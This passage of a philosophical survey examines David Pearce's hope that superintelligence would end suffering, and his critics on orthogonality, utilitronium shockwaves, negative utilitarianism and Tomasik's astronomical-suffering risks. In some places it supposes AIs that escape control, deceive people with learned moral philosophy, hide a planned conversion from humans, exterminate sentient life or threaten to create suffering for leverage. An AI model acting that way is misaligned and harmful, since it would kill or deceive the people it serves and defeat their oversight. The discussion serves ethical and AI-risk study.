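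The commenter objected that Pearce came close to assuming his conclusion, because a widening circle of compassion was most of what he had to establish. The commenter added that it wasn't obvious the circle was widening at the time, and suspected that minds that favour themselves gather resources better than impartial ones.

Pearce conceded there was "no guarantee" that people who were better at taking others' perspectives would act on that understanding. His example was factory farming, which had kept growing while concern for animals increased. He suspected that cultured meat would do more to end it. This concession fits the weak benevolence he relied on in 2007 better than it fits the confident parts of his chapter.

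Pearce continued to hope that superintelligences would escape the illusion that the world centres on them. Losing that illusion would help make humans less selfish, but a paperclip maximiser isn't selfish. It gives no weight to anyone's welfare, including its own, so Pearce needed a separate argument that it should care about welfare at all.

### Jonatas Müller and other allies

Few people in these discussions took Pearce's side. In March 2013, Armstrong announced in a post, *Arguing orthogonality published form*, that a journal had accepted his paper. In a comment on the post, one LessWrong user recalled arguing for orthogonality against two opponents, "davidpearce and whowhowho".

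The user whowhowho argued that understanding suffering with empathy means suffering too, and that a rational mind might discover objective moral truths. Another user, wedrifid, replied that this kind of reasoning belonged in a philosophy department. The quarrel that followed was mostly about whether LessWrong was a cult. The user pragmatist defended part of Pearce's case but disagreed with how he had framed it.

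The fullest statement from an ally was *Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis*, which Jonatas Müller posted on 10 March 2013. He had reached similar conclusions before the hamburger debate, and Armstrong's 2012 draft had cited him as someone who expected minds to converge on a particular moral theory. The post was unpopular on LessWrong, where its score was −17.

Müller's reasoning can be set out in four steps:

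1. People can doubt almost anything about the outside world, but not that their good feelings are good and their bad feelings bad.
2. Only good and bad feelings therefore have value in themselves, and people who value other things for their own sake are making a mistake.
3. Personal identity is an illusion, so nobody has grounds for favouring their own feelings over those of others.
4. A superintelligence would find all this easy to see, and would give weight to the feelings of every sentient being.

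He stated the third step more carefully in the comments. He suggested that people might be 100% sure of their own experiences and 95% sure of anyone else's. They could then give their own feelings about 5% more weight, which is a small amount of selfishness by human standards.

A commenter called Carl thought the second step was little more than an assertion. Even if pleasure is certainly good, it doesn't follow that nothing else is. People feel the appeal of fairness directly, just as they feel pleasure, and Müller needed a reason to trust one feeling and not the other. Müller answered that a feeling of anger or unfairness is about the outside world and could be mistaken, while a good feeling is simply good. That is a reason to be more certain about pleasure, but it doesn't show that everything else is worthless. Carl also observed that someone could just as easily call every desire a mistake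 unless it helped a person leave more descendants, and asked why anyone should be moved by Müller's standard instead.

Carl also pointed out that programmers can already write software with preferences about the world that don't involve anything like pleasure. Müller conceded much of this. He agreed that people could build machines incapable of good or bad feelings. He said such machines might not believe in moral truths at all unless they inferred from living things that these feelings existed, or deduced it from scratch.

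In the post itself he conceded more, writing that less intelligent designers might force a superintelligence to behave unethically. He called such human error the gravest existential risk. He rejected orthogonality for minds with complete understanding but accepted that people might still build a dangerous machine, a danger the Singularity Institute would have agreed about.

### Later arguments against orthogonality

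Later critics have mostly stopped arguing about whether a paperclip maximiser could exist. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that Armstrong attacked only an extreme form of convergence, in which every superintelligence ends up with one of a few goals. Someone could reject this and still think that most superintelligences would have similar goals. The essay also criticises defenders of orthogonality for treating the possibility of hostile machines as a reason to expect them.

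The warning is fair, but Armstrong had been careful about the difference. He wrote that the thesis described people's ignorance as well as what was possible, and that as people learned how designers would really build AI, the range of likely goals would narrow, either to what the designers wanted or to particular kinds of mistake.

Vincent C. Müller (no connection with Jonatas Müller's post) and Cannon found a different problem in the standard argument for AI risk. The argument's first premise is that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, and its second is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. They argue that "intelligence" means general intelligence in the first premise but only skill at achieving goals in the second. This resembles Pearce's complaint that the Institute defined intelligence too narrowly. Defenders can use the narrower meaning in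 both premises, but they then have to show that a machine could take control without the wider abilities that might lead it to question its goal.

Other critics still hope that reason would correct a bad goal. They cite the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. His preference looks irrational, and these critics think a superintelligence would find a desire for paperclips irrational in the same way. But Parfit's man makes no factual mistake about Tuesdays or pain, so it isn't clear how greater intelligence would change his preference.

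The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has made a more modest objection. On the usual account, a paperclip maximiser would master human moral philosophy to deceive people, yet would never use it to question its own goal. Aaronson accepts that this is possible but denies that it is trivial.

Some arguments rely on competition instead of moral insight. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point, because something will eventually knock the pencil over. It argues that an AI that spends no resources on useless paperclips will displace one that does.

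A LessWrong post of April 2026, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, develops this idea and credits much of it to the philosopher Nick Land. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality, but denies that training, self-modification and competition are likely to produce such a machine. A paperclip maximiser has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its picture of the world changes, and it has to resist changes that would make it more adaptable. The post predicts that machines without these burdens will outcompete it, and that their ultimate goal will be greater intelligence.

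The argument's weak point is that a paperclip maximiser could postpone making paperclips. It could spend centuries gathering resources and becoming more intelligent, behaving almost exactly like its rivals until it had beaten them. The post acknowledges this and replies that what begins as a means tends to become an end. Humans provide some evidence for this, since they often come to love work they first did for money. But one AI might win early and suppress all competition, which the post calls the real crux. The post answers that keeping control for ever would demand a great deal of intelligence, but this doesn't show that the winner would stop wanting paperclips.

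One commenter pointed out that ants are enormously successful without being very intelligent, and that large numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might outcompete a few brilliant ones. Another asked who had ever claimed that a machine would keep a simple goal acquired in training unchanged through every improvement. The strong form of orthogonality described on Arbital is only the claim that creating an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder than pursuing that goal. It doesn't cover whether the goal will survive competition.

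The debate has therefore moved towards Pearce's 2012 question of what minds will tend to want, rather than what they could want. But the 2026 post does little to support his expectation that superintelligence would end suffering. It predicts that superintelligences will seek more intelligence, possibly with complete indifference to human survival, and its argument that they would not pursue paperclips as a goal applies equally to kindness.

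## A superintelligence that ends suffering by replacing life

A superintelligence could end suffering by replacing everyone who suffers with something happier. Pearce raised this possibility in his 2012 chapter and discussed it at more length on Facebook. The superintelligence would turn people, animals and all the other matter it could reach into utilitronium, which is matter arranged to produce as much bliss as possible. Nothing there would suffer again, so Pearce's expectation would have come true, but no one now alive would survive and everything people had made would be destroyed.

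Some writers prefer the word "hedonium", which EA Forum's *Hedonium* traces to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman. *Utilitronium*, by Vladimir_Nesov, PeerInfinity and ignoranceprior, uses Pearce's word more broadly, for matter that produces the most of whatever a given mind values, which for a paperclip maximiser is paperclips.

### From the greatest happiness to a shockwave

The argument for converting everything has five steps:

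1. People should always bring about the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, as classical utilitarians believe.
2. Happiness counts equally whenever it occurs.
3. Advanced technology could rearrange almost any matter into the form that produces the most happiness.
4. Living bodies almost certainly don't have that form.
5. So anyone with the technology ought to convert everything within reach, including people.

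Step (2) makes the distant future important. If happiness lost 1% of its value for each year of delay, bliss a thousand years away would count for about one part in 23,000. Light takes roughly 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so bliss on its far side would count for practically nothing. Pearce thought a utilitarian could not accept any such discount. (He wrote that a rate "indistinguishable from zero" was unacceptable, but his argument requires such a rate.) Without a discount, a classical utilitarian should start working towards the conversion now, even if the technology is millennia away.

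Step (4) follows from how bodies evolved. *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (Baum and Owe, 2022) points out that evolution shaped humans to reproduce, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the same design also produced the most moral value.

The "shockwave" is the spread of this conversion. Self-replicating probes would leave Earth at nearly the speed of light and convert the galaxy, then neighbouring galaxies, until the expansion of the universe put the rest out of reach.

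Pearce thought a universe full of paperclips "fanciful" but one full of utilitronium possible. One reason to agree is that many philosophers accept step (1), while nobody wants a universe of paperclips. Pearce himself does not accept step (1), and he suggested that the utilitronium shockwave might be a reductio ad absurdum of classical utilitarianism. He also worried that people would associate the practical case for ending suffering with wild speculation about the cosmos, and in public he preferred to talk about gradients of bliss.

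### Why this is not wireheading

A wirehead is no threat to anyone else, because a man with an electrode in his pleasure centre has stopped caring about other goals. As Pearce put it, a junkie isn't driven to turn the rest of the world into junkies. A civilisation that launched a shockwave would be pursuing a moral goal with great skill. It would have to design the probes, power them and keep them working, which it couldn't do in a state of uniform bliss.

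The two also differ in how they spread. Pearce relied on natural selection to stop wireheads from taking over, because wireheads don't reproduce. Self-copying probes reproduce very well, so natural selection wouldn't stop them. Eventually the civilisation would convert itself too, apart from whatever intelligence the probes still needed. Pearce therefore called utilitarian superintelligence "ultimately self-subverting" in 2020, but it would subvert itself only after converting everyone else.

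### Ord's charge and the genie

Toby Ord published his essay against negative utilitarianism in February 2013, hoping to change the minds of friends who held the theory. He repeated R. N. Smart's charge that a consistent negative utilitarian would support destroying the world, even by violent means. Ord also called the theory callous. He imagined a joyful utopia whose inhabitants are about to lose almost all their happiness, leaving them only the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes. A negative utilitarian who thinks that only suffering counts would see nothing wrong with this. One who also uses happiness to choose between outcomes with equal suffering would object, but would still impose the same loss on everyone to spare one inhabitant the pain of pricking a thumb on a rose.

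He had a different argument against the view he attributed to Pearce, that some suffering is too terrible for any happiness to outweigh. He imagined 100 levels of suffering between a pinprick and extreme agony, each barely worse than the one below. If each level is at most twice as bad as the last, the agony is at most 2<sup>100</sup> times as bad as the pinprick. That number is enormous but finite, so enough happiness could outweigh the agony. To avoid this conclusion, Pearce would have to say that at some point a barely noticeable increase in suffering makes things infinitely worse.

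Pearce replied in a Facebook post, which the contents page of *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (Pearce, 2017) dates to 2013. He argued that Ord's objection applies to classical rather than negative utilitarianism. In his view, a classical utilitarian is obliged to turn Ord, his memories and the rest of civilisation into utilitronium, while a negative utilitarian has no duties left once suffering has ended and can leave a happy civilisation alone.

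To answer the charge of callousness, Pearce imagined a genie who offers one person ever-increasing bliss at the price of another's ever-increasing agony. The agony grows exponentially, but the bliss grows faster still. With invented numbers, the first four years might look like this:

| Year | One person's bliss | The other's agony | Bliss minus agony |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
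| 3 | 512 | 8 | 504 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 16 | 65,520 |

A classical utilitarian has to accept an offer to end suffering by replacing life, and can feel saintly about accepting. Pearce would politely decline, and he asked which of the two choices was callous.

The example is also a problem for more moderate theories. If suffering counts for 100 times as much as happiness, the offer looks bad in the third year (512 − 800 = −288) but excellent in the fourth (65,536 − 1,600 = 63,936). A utilitarian who would refuse the offer however long it lasts has to hold either that some agony can't be outweighed by any amount of happiness or that extra bliss eventually adds almost no value.

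But the genie's offer is repugnant partly because one person suffers for another's pleasure. Ord had described a case without this feature, in which everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in their own lives to gain 10 units of happiness. Negative utilitarians would have to stop them. If the genie offered a woman a week of toothache followed by 50 years of bliss, she might well accept, and it would be odd to call her callous. So the genie's original offer is a strong objection to adding up happiness across different people, but weaker evidence that happiness can't outweigh suffering.

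### Does the reply answer the charge?

In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) developed Pearce's reply into a longer defence of negative utilitarianism and credited Pearce with some of the cases. The table compares what the two theories require if everything can happen painlessly. "Negative" here means the version in which only suffering counts.

| Possible action | Classical | Negative |
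|---|---|---|
| End a world with more happiness than suffering ahead, and replace it with nothing | Forbidden | Required |
| End a paradise where one pinprick lies ahead, and replace it with nothing | Forbidden | Required |
| Kill everyone in a paradise without suffering, and replace them with slightly happier beings | Required | Optional |

Ord's charge therefore still applies to negative utilitarianism, and Pearce has shown that a similar one applies to classical utilitarianism. Pearce's point is a fair reply to a classical utilitarian who uses the charge as a reason to switch theories, which is all that Knutsson claimed, but it does not reassure anyone who rejects both theories.

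Knutsson thought the classical version was, if anything, worse. He argued that killing to prevent suffering resembles putting down an injured animal, whereas killing to create extra happiness has no such excuse. But most people have not asked to be killed to end their suffering. Knutsson also believes that no experience is better than neutral, so in his view the dead would lose nothing good. Readers who think some of their own experiences have been better than neutral will find his comparison less persuasive.

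In BLTC Research's *The Pinprick Argument*, an essay signed with his initials and dated 2005, Pearce had already conceded that a negative utilitarian is "logically compelled" to accept painless destruction of the world. He defended the view on practical grounds, arguing that even planning the destruction would cause distress and that the plan would fail anyway, because probably nobody would ever build a doomsday device.

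The distress defence is weak, since a few conspirators' unease is tiny compared with centuries of suffering. The other defence depends on what people can build, and Pearce later became less confident about that. In 2012 he wrote that negative utilitarians might "quite conceivably take direct action" to end life. If they might succeed, he can't rely on their certain failure. Nor can he object that humans must survive to rescue other animals on Earth if the weapon would kill those animals too.

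His claim that a negative utilitarian would spare a happy civilisation also depends on the version of the theory. If happiness counts for nothing, a negative utilitarian has no reason to launch a shockwave, but Ord's complaint about muzak and potatoes applies in full. In the lexical version, whose label Pearce accepted in 2025, happiness decides between options with equal suffering. Once suffering has ended, a lexical negative utilitarian would therefore choose the happiest painless option, which would be the shockwave, provided it caused no suffering. People would be distressed to learn that it was coming, but a superintelligence could avoid this by not telling them.

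Knutsson noted that an AI that killed everyone might go on to spread through space and create vastly more sentient beings. This gives a negative utilitarian a reason not to use AI to end life, because those beings might suffer, whereas for a classical utilitarian the spread could be the whole purpose. He thought even a classical utilitarian would probably do best to develop AI carefully and peacefully, since a failed attempt could lose the potential happiness or create enormous suffering instead.

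### Leaving people an island

Pearce proposed a compromise in which the shockwave would convert only matter outside the region where people or their descendants live, leaving a "negligible island (or archipelago)" of minds on gradients of bliss. He called this theoretically inelegant but effective in practice. He expected few objections, since most people would not care if someone converted a rock on the far side of the Moon.

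Bostrom suggested something similar in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, with the whole Milky Way as the island. This would give up only a tiny fraction of all galaxies. Baum and Owe cited estimates of at least 100 billion in the universe, although probes could reach only some of them. Earth's inhabitants would lose the chance to expand and perhaps some of their astronomy, but so far they have sent only five probes towards the stars.

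The mathematician Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objected that the fraction of the universe spared is irrelevant. What happens in other galaxies is the same either way, so the choice is only about the Milky Way. Sparing it might mean 10<sup>24</sup> thriving beings instead of 10<sup>45</sup> even happier ones. By classical utilitarian standards, that would be far worse than every crime in history combined. Häggström admitted sharing Bostrom's preference for sparing the galaxy, but denied that someone who chose this could claim to give morality great weight.

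He is right that a strict classical utilitarian can't accept the compromise as the best outcome. It could still be a sensible bargain between parties who need each other's cooperation or are unsure which theory is true. Baum and Owe thought the case for preserving Earth and its surroundings was strong but not definitive. The bargain works less well with a superintelligence that needs nothing from humans, because it would have no reason to offer them an island unless its goals already included doing so.

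The compromise also assumes that nobody lives in the region to be converted. If happy civilisations live there, people on Earth have no right to consent on their behalf.

### Which kind of bliss?

Pearce called the best arrangement of utilitronium "very much an open question", even for a classical utilitarian, and it might not be uniform. He thought a few minds the size of Jupiter might have experiences so sublime that they were worth more than a universe full of tiny pleasures, just as torturing one vast mind might be worse than a trillion pinpricks. In 2020 he suggested that for the foreseeable future utilitronium might only power the reward pathways of living beings.

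In *The potatium shockwave*, Trammell (2019) considered what would happen if better experiences took disproportionately more resources to produce. Suppose a mild pleasure worth 1 takes one unit of energy, and a peak experience worth 10 takes 100 units. The energy for one peak could then produce 100 mild pleasures, worth 100 in total. According to an AI-generated abstract of the essay, the greatest total would come from mediocre experiences, though higher quality would be worthwhile if time were limited. So people might give up their lives for a universe of mild contentment that few of them would have chosen. The result would be different if peaks took little energy.

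### Whether a benevolent superintelligence needs guidance

Knowing exactly how the bliss and the agony would feel doesn't settle whether to accept the genie's offer. Two superintelligences could understand every experience equally well and still disagree about the offer, because one added up happiness across people and the other refused to. So even if intelligence made a superintelligence benevolent, people may still need to choose its goals.

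Pearce could answer that a mind able to grasp every point of view would understand that people want to go on living. But in his chapter only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, and a sudden, painless conversion would frustrate that wish without anybody feeling it. He also doubts that people have lasting selves to lose. On Facebook he noted that people lose their sense of self during sexual ecstasy, yet hardly anyone complains that it lasts too long. However, they expect to regain that sense afterwards. In 2012 he promised that a full-spectrum superintelligence couldn't wantonly hurt anyone, yet in the same sentence he allowed that it might turn a person's matter into "a blissful smart angel". By 2020 he was calling the shockwave, at least intuitively, an "archetypically non-friendly outcome".

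A superintelligence might know better than people which moral theory is true. Bostrom considered telling an AI to do whatever is morally right, but recognized that it might then kill everyone to make room for bliss. He preferred the island, even if choosing it was not morally right. Häggström described a bleaker possibility, in which the AI discovers that every life contains more suffering than pleasure. The highest achievable total of pleasure minus suffering would then be zero, and the AI would reach it by exterminating all sentient beings.

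Anyone who wants to rule out these results has to give the superintelligence a goal that includes more than the balance of pleasure and pain, such as respect for a person's refusal to be converted. Even with the compromise, Baum and Owe left open where to draw the boundary, what to maximise beyond it and what to do inside it. People would have to settle these questions before the launch, because probes travelling at nearly the speed of light would be almost impossible to recall.

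## Critics who feared that advanced technology would increase suffering

A utilitronium shockwave would at least end suffering. For a negative utilitarian, it would be far worse if people or their machines spread through the galaxy and took suffering with them. Brian Tomasik, an ethics writer and former Microsoft data scientist, has argued since 2011 that the spread of suffering is more likely.

Tomasik shares Pearce's goal, and wrote in *Why I Don't Focus on the Hedonistic Imperative* (2016) that Pearce's manifesto was one of the main reasons he made suffering his priority. He doesn't dispute claim (1), that technology could end suffering. But he doubts claim (2), that people will use it to do so, and rejects claim (3), that any sufficiently intelligent mind would.

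In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, which he revised until 2019, Tomasik (2011) estimated a probability of about 70% that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevented. He reached this figure by judgement rather than calculation. It does not count happiness, which he accepted would plausibly increase too, so a classical utilitarian could agree with him and still favour colonisation.

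### How suffering could multiply

Settlers could spread wildlife beyond Earth by terraforming planets (altering them so that Earth's plants and animals can live there) or by sending out capsules of living cells to start evolution on distant worlds. Some people consider this a duty. Tomasik quoted the writer Marshall Savage, who thought that refusing to spread life would be "a crime of unutterable magnitude". But many animals have far more young than can survive, and most of them die in pain soon after birth. Anyone who copied nature onto a new planet would copy this suffering too, even if they meant no harm.

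Wildlife may be a smaller worry than digital minds. Tomasik expected terraforming to take thousands of years, and digital minds, which don't need air or soil, to arrive well before then. A commenter on *Wild animal welfare in the far future* guessed that most settlers would live in artificial habitats in space and so would take few vertebrates with them.

A civilisation with enormous computing power might also simulate living things. Scientists curious about aliens could simulate evolution on millions of imaginary planets, and each simulation might include animals that starve. AIs preparing for war could simulate battles to see who would win. More detailed simulations would be more accurate, but soldiers simulated in enough detail might actually feel pain.

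Tomasik thought that ordinary software could suffer as well. His example was reinforcement learning, in which a program changes its behaviour in response to rewards and penalties. A large AI might run vast numbers of such programs as parts of itself, which he called "suffering subroutines". If some worked enough like the pain processes in an animal's brain, they might feel pain. Nobody would have wanted this, but "profit and power may take precedence over pity". Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models, so Tomasik was right that the method would be useful on a large scale. It is still unknown whether anything trained this way can suffer.

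His most general argument starts from the fact that only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light reaches Earth. If a civilisation captured all of the Sun's light to run computers, and these produced only a millionth as much suffering per unit of energy as Earth does now, total suffering would still be about 2,000 times today's. A civilisation could therefore be far kinder than ours and still contain much more suffering. The argument depends on how many of those computations could be sentient.

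Human extinction would not necessarily prevent any of this. A paperclip maximiser would destroy wildlife wherever it went, which might appeal to a negative utilitarian, but Tomasik pointed out that it would still need science and engineering. It might experiment on sentient creatures and build huge numbers of intelligent robots to run its factories, mines and power stations. He thought some machines of this kind would cause more suffering than a Friendly AI and others less.

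### Why good intentions might not prevent it

Kind people may not be in control. Tomasik cited a scenario from Bostrom in which agents that only compete replace those who spend time on fun and relationships. Only a "singleton", a single power strong enough to stop the competition, could prevent this, and it would have to keep its good values while redesigning itself.

In 2016 Tomasik applied the same reasoning to gradients of bliss. Evolution produced animals that feel both pleasure and pain, which may mean that pain serves some functions better than gradients of bliss would. If so, people who kept the capacity to suffer could outcompete those who gave it up. Pearce had already answered a similar point on Facebook, arguing that natural selection favours whatever guides behaviour well, however it feels, so it would not have favoured gradients of bliss even if they worked just as well. This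 is a good reason not to infer much from what evolution produced, but it doesn't show that a blissful population could compete with one that can suffer.

Greater understanding would not necessarily make people kinder, either. Tomasik observed that many brilliant people eat meat despite knowing full well how animals suffer for it, and he thought a superintelligence could be the same. Pearce replied in 2012 that such people don't fully grasp the suffering. He sounded less sure in Perry's 2018 interview with both men, *The Metaethics of Joy, Suffering, and Artificial Intelligence*. Near the start, he said there was "no guarantee" that a posthuman superintelligence would share humans' concern with suffering.

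Some people argue that humanity should survive and expand to keep its options open, since later generations could stop spreading through space if they discovered that it was bad. Tomasik replied that the argument assumes that those generations would act on what they learned. He expected most people who found a huge new source of computing power to use it to create more minds, some of which might suffer terribly.

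Pearce had hoped that humanity's descendants would send "cosmic rescue missions" to help suffering animals on other planets. Tomasik liked the idea but doubted that such missions would relieve more suffering than spreading life to other planets would cause. Nobody has found alien life, any that exists may be bacteria, and environmentalists might want to leave it alone. More planets can probably support life than already have it, so there would be more places to spread suffering than to relieve it. Spreading it would also be easier, because a capsule sent to another planet would only have to start life there, while a rescue mission would have to look after the life it found.

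Tomasik also considered whether humans should settle the galaxy to stop crueller aliens from doing so. In his example, humane settlers would cause 0.5 units of suffering and anyone else would cause 1, and humane people have a 50% chance of losing control of the settlement to a rogue AI or ruthless competitors. The expected suffering if humans go is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 units. If humans stay at home, the expected suffering equals the probability that aliens come instead, so going is better only if that probability is above 75%, which Tomasik found hard to believe. He admitted that other assumptions would give other answers. Humans might even do worse than aliens, because they would tend to create minds like their own, which they would be more likely to recognise as suffering.

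### A small chance of a very large harm

Someone who thinks Tomasik much too pessimistic, and abolition likely, could still have reason to worry that advanced technology will increase suffering. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 95% chance that the future contains no suffering and a 5% chance that it contains 1,000 times as much as today. The expected amount of suffering is then 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 times today's.

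If the world now contains 1 unit of suffering and the bad outcome would contain 1,000, the chance of that outcome would have to be below 0.1% for expected suffering to be lower than it is today. Reducing the chance from 5% to 4% would prevent an expected 10 units, ten times as much suffering as there is now.

A well-known weakness of calculations like this is that anyone can make an unlikely disaster dominate the result by imagining a bigger one. If the bad outcome contained a billion units, a one-in-a-million chance of it would add 1,000 units to the expected total, and nobody can tell a chance that small from zero. The calculation is therefore only as good as the reasons for thinking the disaster could happen and would be roughly that large. Tomasik offered such reasons, but Pearce's replies, if they succeed, would bring the 5% close to zero.

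### Smallpox and the cuckoo clock

In the Facebook posts, which date from before 2014, Pearce replied to a man he addressed only as Adriano, who worried that suffering might return. Pearce agreed that things could go wrong, and mentioned simulations of humanity's ancestors, wildlife on barren planets, conscious computers and the creation of new universes. But he suggested that unpleasant experiences might be "a tiny subset" of all possible experiences, and that intelligent beings would no more bring them back than reintroduce smallpox. In another post he called them a small, well-defined class of states that posthumans "would no more recreate than the cuckoo-clock".

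Pearce used the smallpox comparison again in 2018, with Tomasik present. The best support for it is a thought experiment from Pearce's September 2025 conversation with Raal. He imagined humans meeting an alien civilisation whose members had lived for generations on gradients of bliss, and asked whether anyone would urge the aliens to reintroduce suffering. He thought hardly anyone would. That seems right, and it suggests that people who had abolished suffering would not choose to restore it.

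But in most of Tomasik's examples, suffering is a side effect of pursuing something else. Farmers put hens in battery cages to produce cheap eggs, a scientist might simulate evolution to learn how animals develop, and a programmer might use a suffering subroutine to complete a calculation. Smallpox has been easy to keep eradicated partly because nobody needs it to get something else they want.

The share of possible states that are unpleasant also matters little, because evolution produced pain without any plan and pain is common across the animal kingdom. In the post that mentions the cuckoo clock, Pearce accepted that there may be as many kinds of painful experience as pleasant ones.

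If the class is well defined, people could ban it, which would help more. Pearce told Perry that he wanted scientists to identify the molecular signature of unpleasant experience and make it biologically impossible for any sentient being to suffer. This could work for animals, but a simulated animal has no molecules to test, so the ban would miss suffering in software, if there is any. Pearce predicted in 2026 that superintelligences would choose to forget suffering. If they did, they might not notice that one of their machines was producing it.

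The smallpox comparison also depends on abolishing suffering before people settle other worlds or run huge simulations. Pearce expects suffering on Earth to last several more centuries, and people could start doing either before then. In 2018 he proposed that humanity solve its problems at home before colonising other solar systems, or "at least wait a few centuries". Tomasik answered that expansion would be hard to stop. He said that almost everybody wishes nobody had developed nuclear weapons, but people developed them anyway. Pearce feared that Tomasik might be right.

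Pearce told Adriano that he thought negative utilitarianism was unlikely to prevail, and admitted that nobody knew what experiments in colonising other solar systems might produce. He could say only that the question needed more research, an answer he called "Lame but true".

### If digital computers can't suffer

Pearce also replies that digital computers will never have experiences. If he is right, simulated animals and suffering subroutines would feel nothing, and most of the suffering Tomasik fears would not occur.

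In a Facebook post, Pearce attributed his philosophical disagreement with Tomasik to their different views of what pain is. Tomasik thinks a program might suffer if it does what the pain processes in a brain do. Pearce thinks pain is a concrete physical thing with a place and a time, while an algorithm is only an abstraction. He pointed out that nerve damage can cause pain that performs no useful function and is just as real as any other pain. This example shows that pain can exist without its usual function, but Pearce needs to show the converse, that the function could exist without pain.

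In the Facebook posts, Pearce accepted that he couldn't prove digital sentience impossible, and he wrote that his theory of consciousness "may most likely be false". That theory is his main reason for predicting that computers will not be conscious, though they might be unconscious for some other reason even if it is wrong. He told Perry that he was "floundering" if conscious minds could emerge in digital computers.

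Tomasik answered in 2016 that even people who share Pearce's view should allow some chance that it is wrong. The future may contain far more machine minds than biological ones, so a small chance could matter a great deal. If Pearce were 99% sure, and the remaining 1% meant 1,000 times today's suffering, the expected amount would still be ten times today's. Vinding questioned Pearce for a similar reason in *Conversation with David Pearce about digital sentience and the binding problem*. Vinding thought that even a slightly better idea of whether computers can suffer could change what altruists should work on.

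By 2025 Pearce had not moved. "Our machines are not going to wake up," he told Raal, and he included large language models.

Even if Pearce is right, some of the danger remains. Settlers could still spread wildlife. Engineers might build computers that aren't digital in the ordinary sense, and Pearce wrote that nobody knows whether advanced quantum computers could have experiences, though he thought life based on them was a remote prospect this century. He was also alarmed by news that scientists had grown miniature human brains in a laboratory. And an AI that felt nothing could still make other beings suffer, as Pearce accepts.

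### From gene editing to AI

The disagreement affects what people who want to end suffering should do now. Tomasik thought it more likely than not that most of Earth's biological life would disappear within a few centuries as machines replaced it. If it survived, he expected that civilisation would either have collapsed and lack the resources for Pearce's programme, or have advanced so far that redesigning ecosystems would take far fewer resources. He saw little reason to start early in either case.

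That reasoning ignores everyone who suffers in the meantime. Tomasik answered that people in rich countries already pay for better moods, so drug companies would have found any easy improvements. But they may have missed some because, as Pearce said in 2025, the brain's opioid system is central to how pleasant life feels and is also the system most associated with addiction, which makes safe drugs hard to develop. He said that current antidepressants fail to adequately help about half of depressed people.

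Tomasik was more pessimistic about animals. "Humanity is just not that compassionate," he wrote, noting that governments had not even outlawed factory farming. People were still arguing about whether to use gene drives against mosquitoes, which could save more than a million human lives a year, so he couldn't imagine them using the same technology just to help insects. Pearce's principle of weak benevolence requires people to help only when helping requires very little sacrifice, but Tomasik preferred to rely on things people already do for selfish reasons, such as clearing wildlife habitat. He tentatively guessed that humans had already reduced total suffering on Earth by about 10% in this way. Many people who care about wild animals would find this a strange way to help, and it does nothing for the animals that remain.

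Tomasik also wondered whether Pearce's programme might make people care less about others' suffering. People who have been depressed may be more likely to prioritise reducing suffering, so a population without depression might be slower to help others. He allowed that richer emotional lives might instead make people more compassionate.

His own priority was to influence the values and institutions that would shape the future, including AI. He did not try to stop space colonisation, because he thought the attempt would almost certainly fail and would make enemies. He proposed a bargain in which people who cared most about suffering would accept colonisation if its supporters accepted safeguards, such as rules against cruel simulations. He compared this to a repeated game in which two players choose whether to cooperate or cheat. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments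 of such games, the most successful strategies never cheated first. The bargain fits the earlier calculation, in which a modest reduction in the chance of disaster would be worth a great deal.

According to the EA Forum entry *Brian Tomasik*, Tomasik co-founded the Foundational Research Institute in 2013, and it became the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020. Its researchers study what they call s-risks, or risks of astronomical suffering. Perry (2018) described these in *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* as risks that might be "hellish in severity" and last for generations.

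The institute worked on AI from early on. Kaj Sotala, one of its researchers, won an AI safety grant in 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. In 2016, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor set out the institute's position in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. They objected that people usually discuss only two futures, extinction and utopia. Humanity could survive without reaching utopia, they argued, and some futures without humans could contain far more suffering than others. They warned about space colonisation by humans or by an AI with the wrong goals.

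By about 2023, most of the Center on Long-Term Risk's researchers were studying the causes of conflict, including how to make AI systems cooperate. The center's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* warns about agents that are willing to cause massive suffering in pursuit of their goals. If two superintelligences were in conflict and only one cared about suffering, the other could threaten to create billions of minds in agony unless it got its way. The threat would work only because its target was compassionate. So even if Pearce is right that some superintelligences will be kind, their kindness could give less scrupulous ones a reason to create suffering.

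Pearce is one of the Center's unpaid advisers, as are Tomasik and Häggström, and EA Forum also lists him on its advisory board. Advising the Center doesn't show that he accepts its forecasts, and he still expects biological minds to lead the way. In the HedWeb slides *Darwinian hellworlds and cosmic rescue missions*, he envisions AI coordinating care for wild animals through a planetary network of drones, satellites and tiny robots. Whoever controlled such a network could use it to protect every wild animal on Earth or to do them enormous harm.
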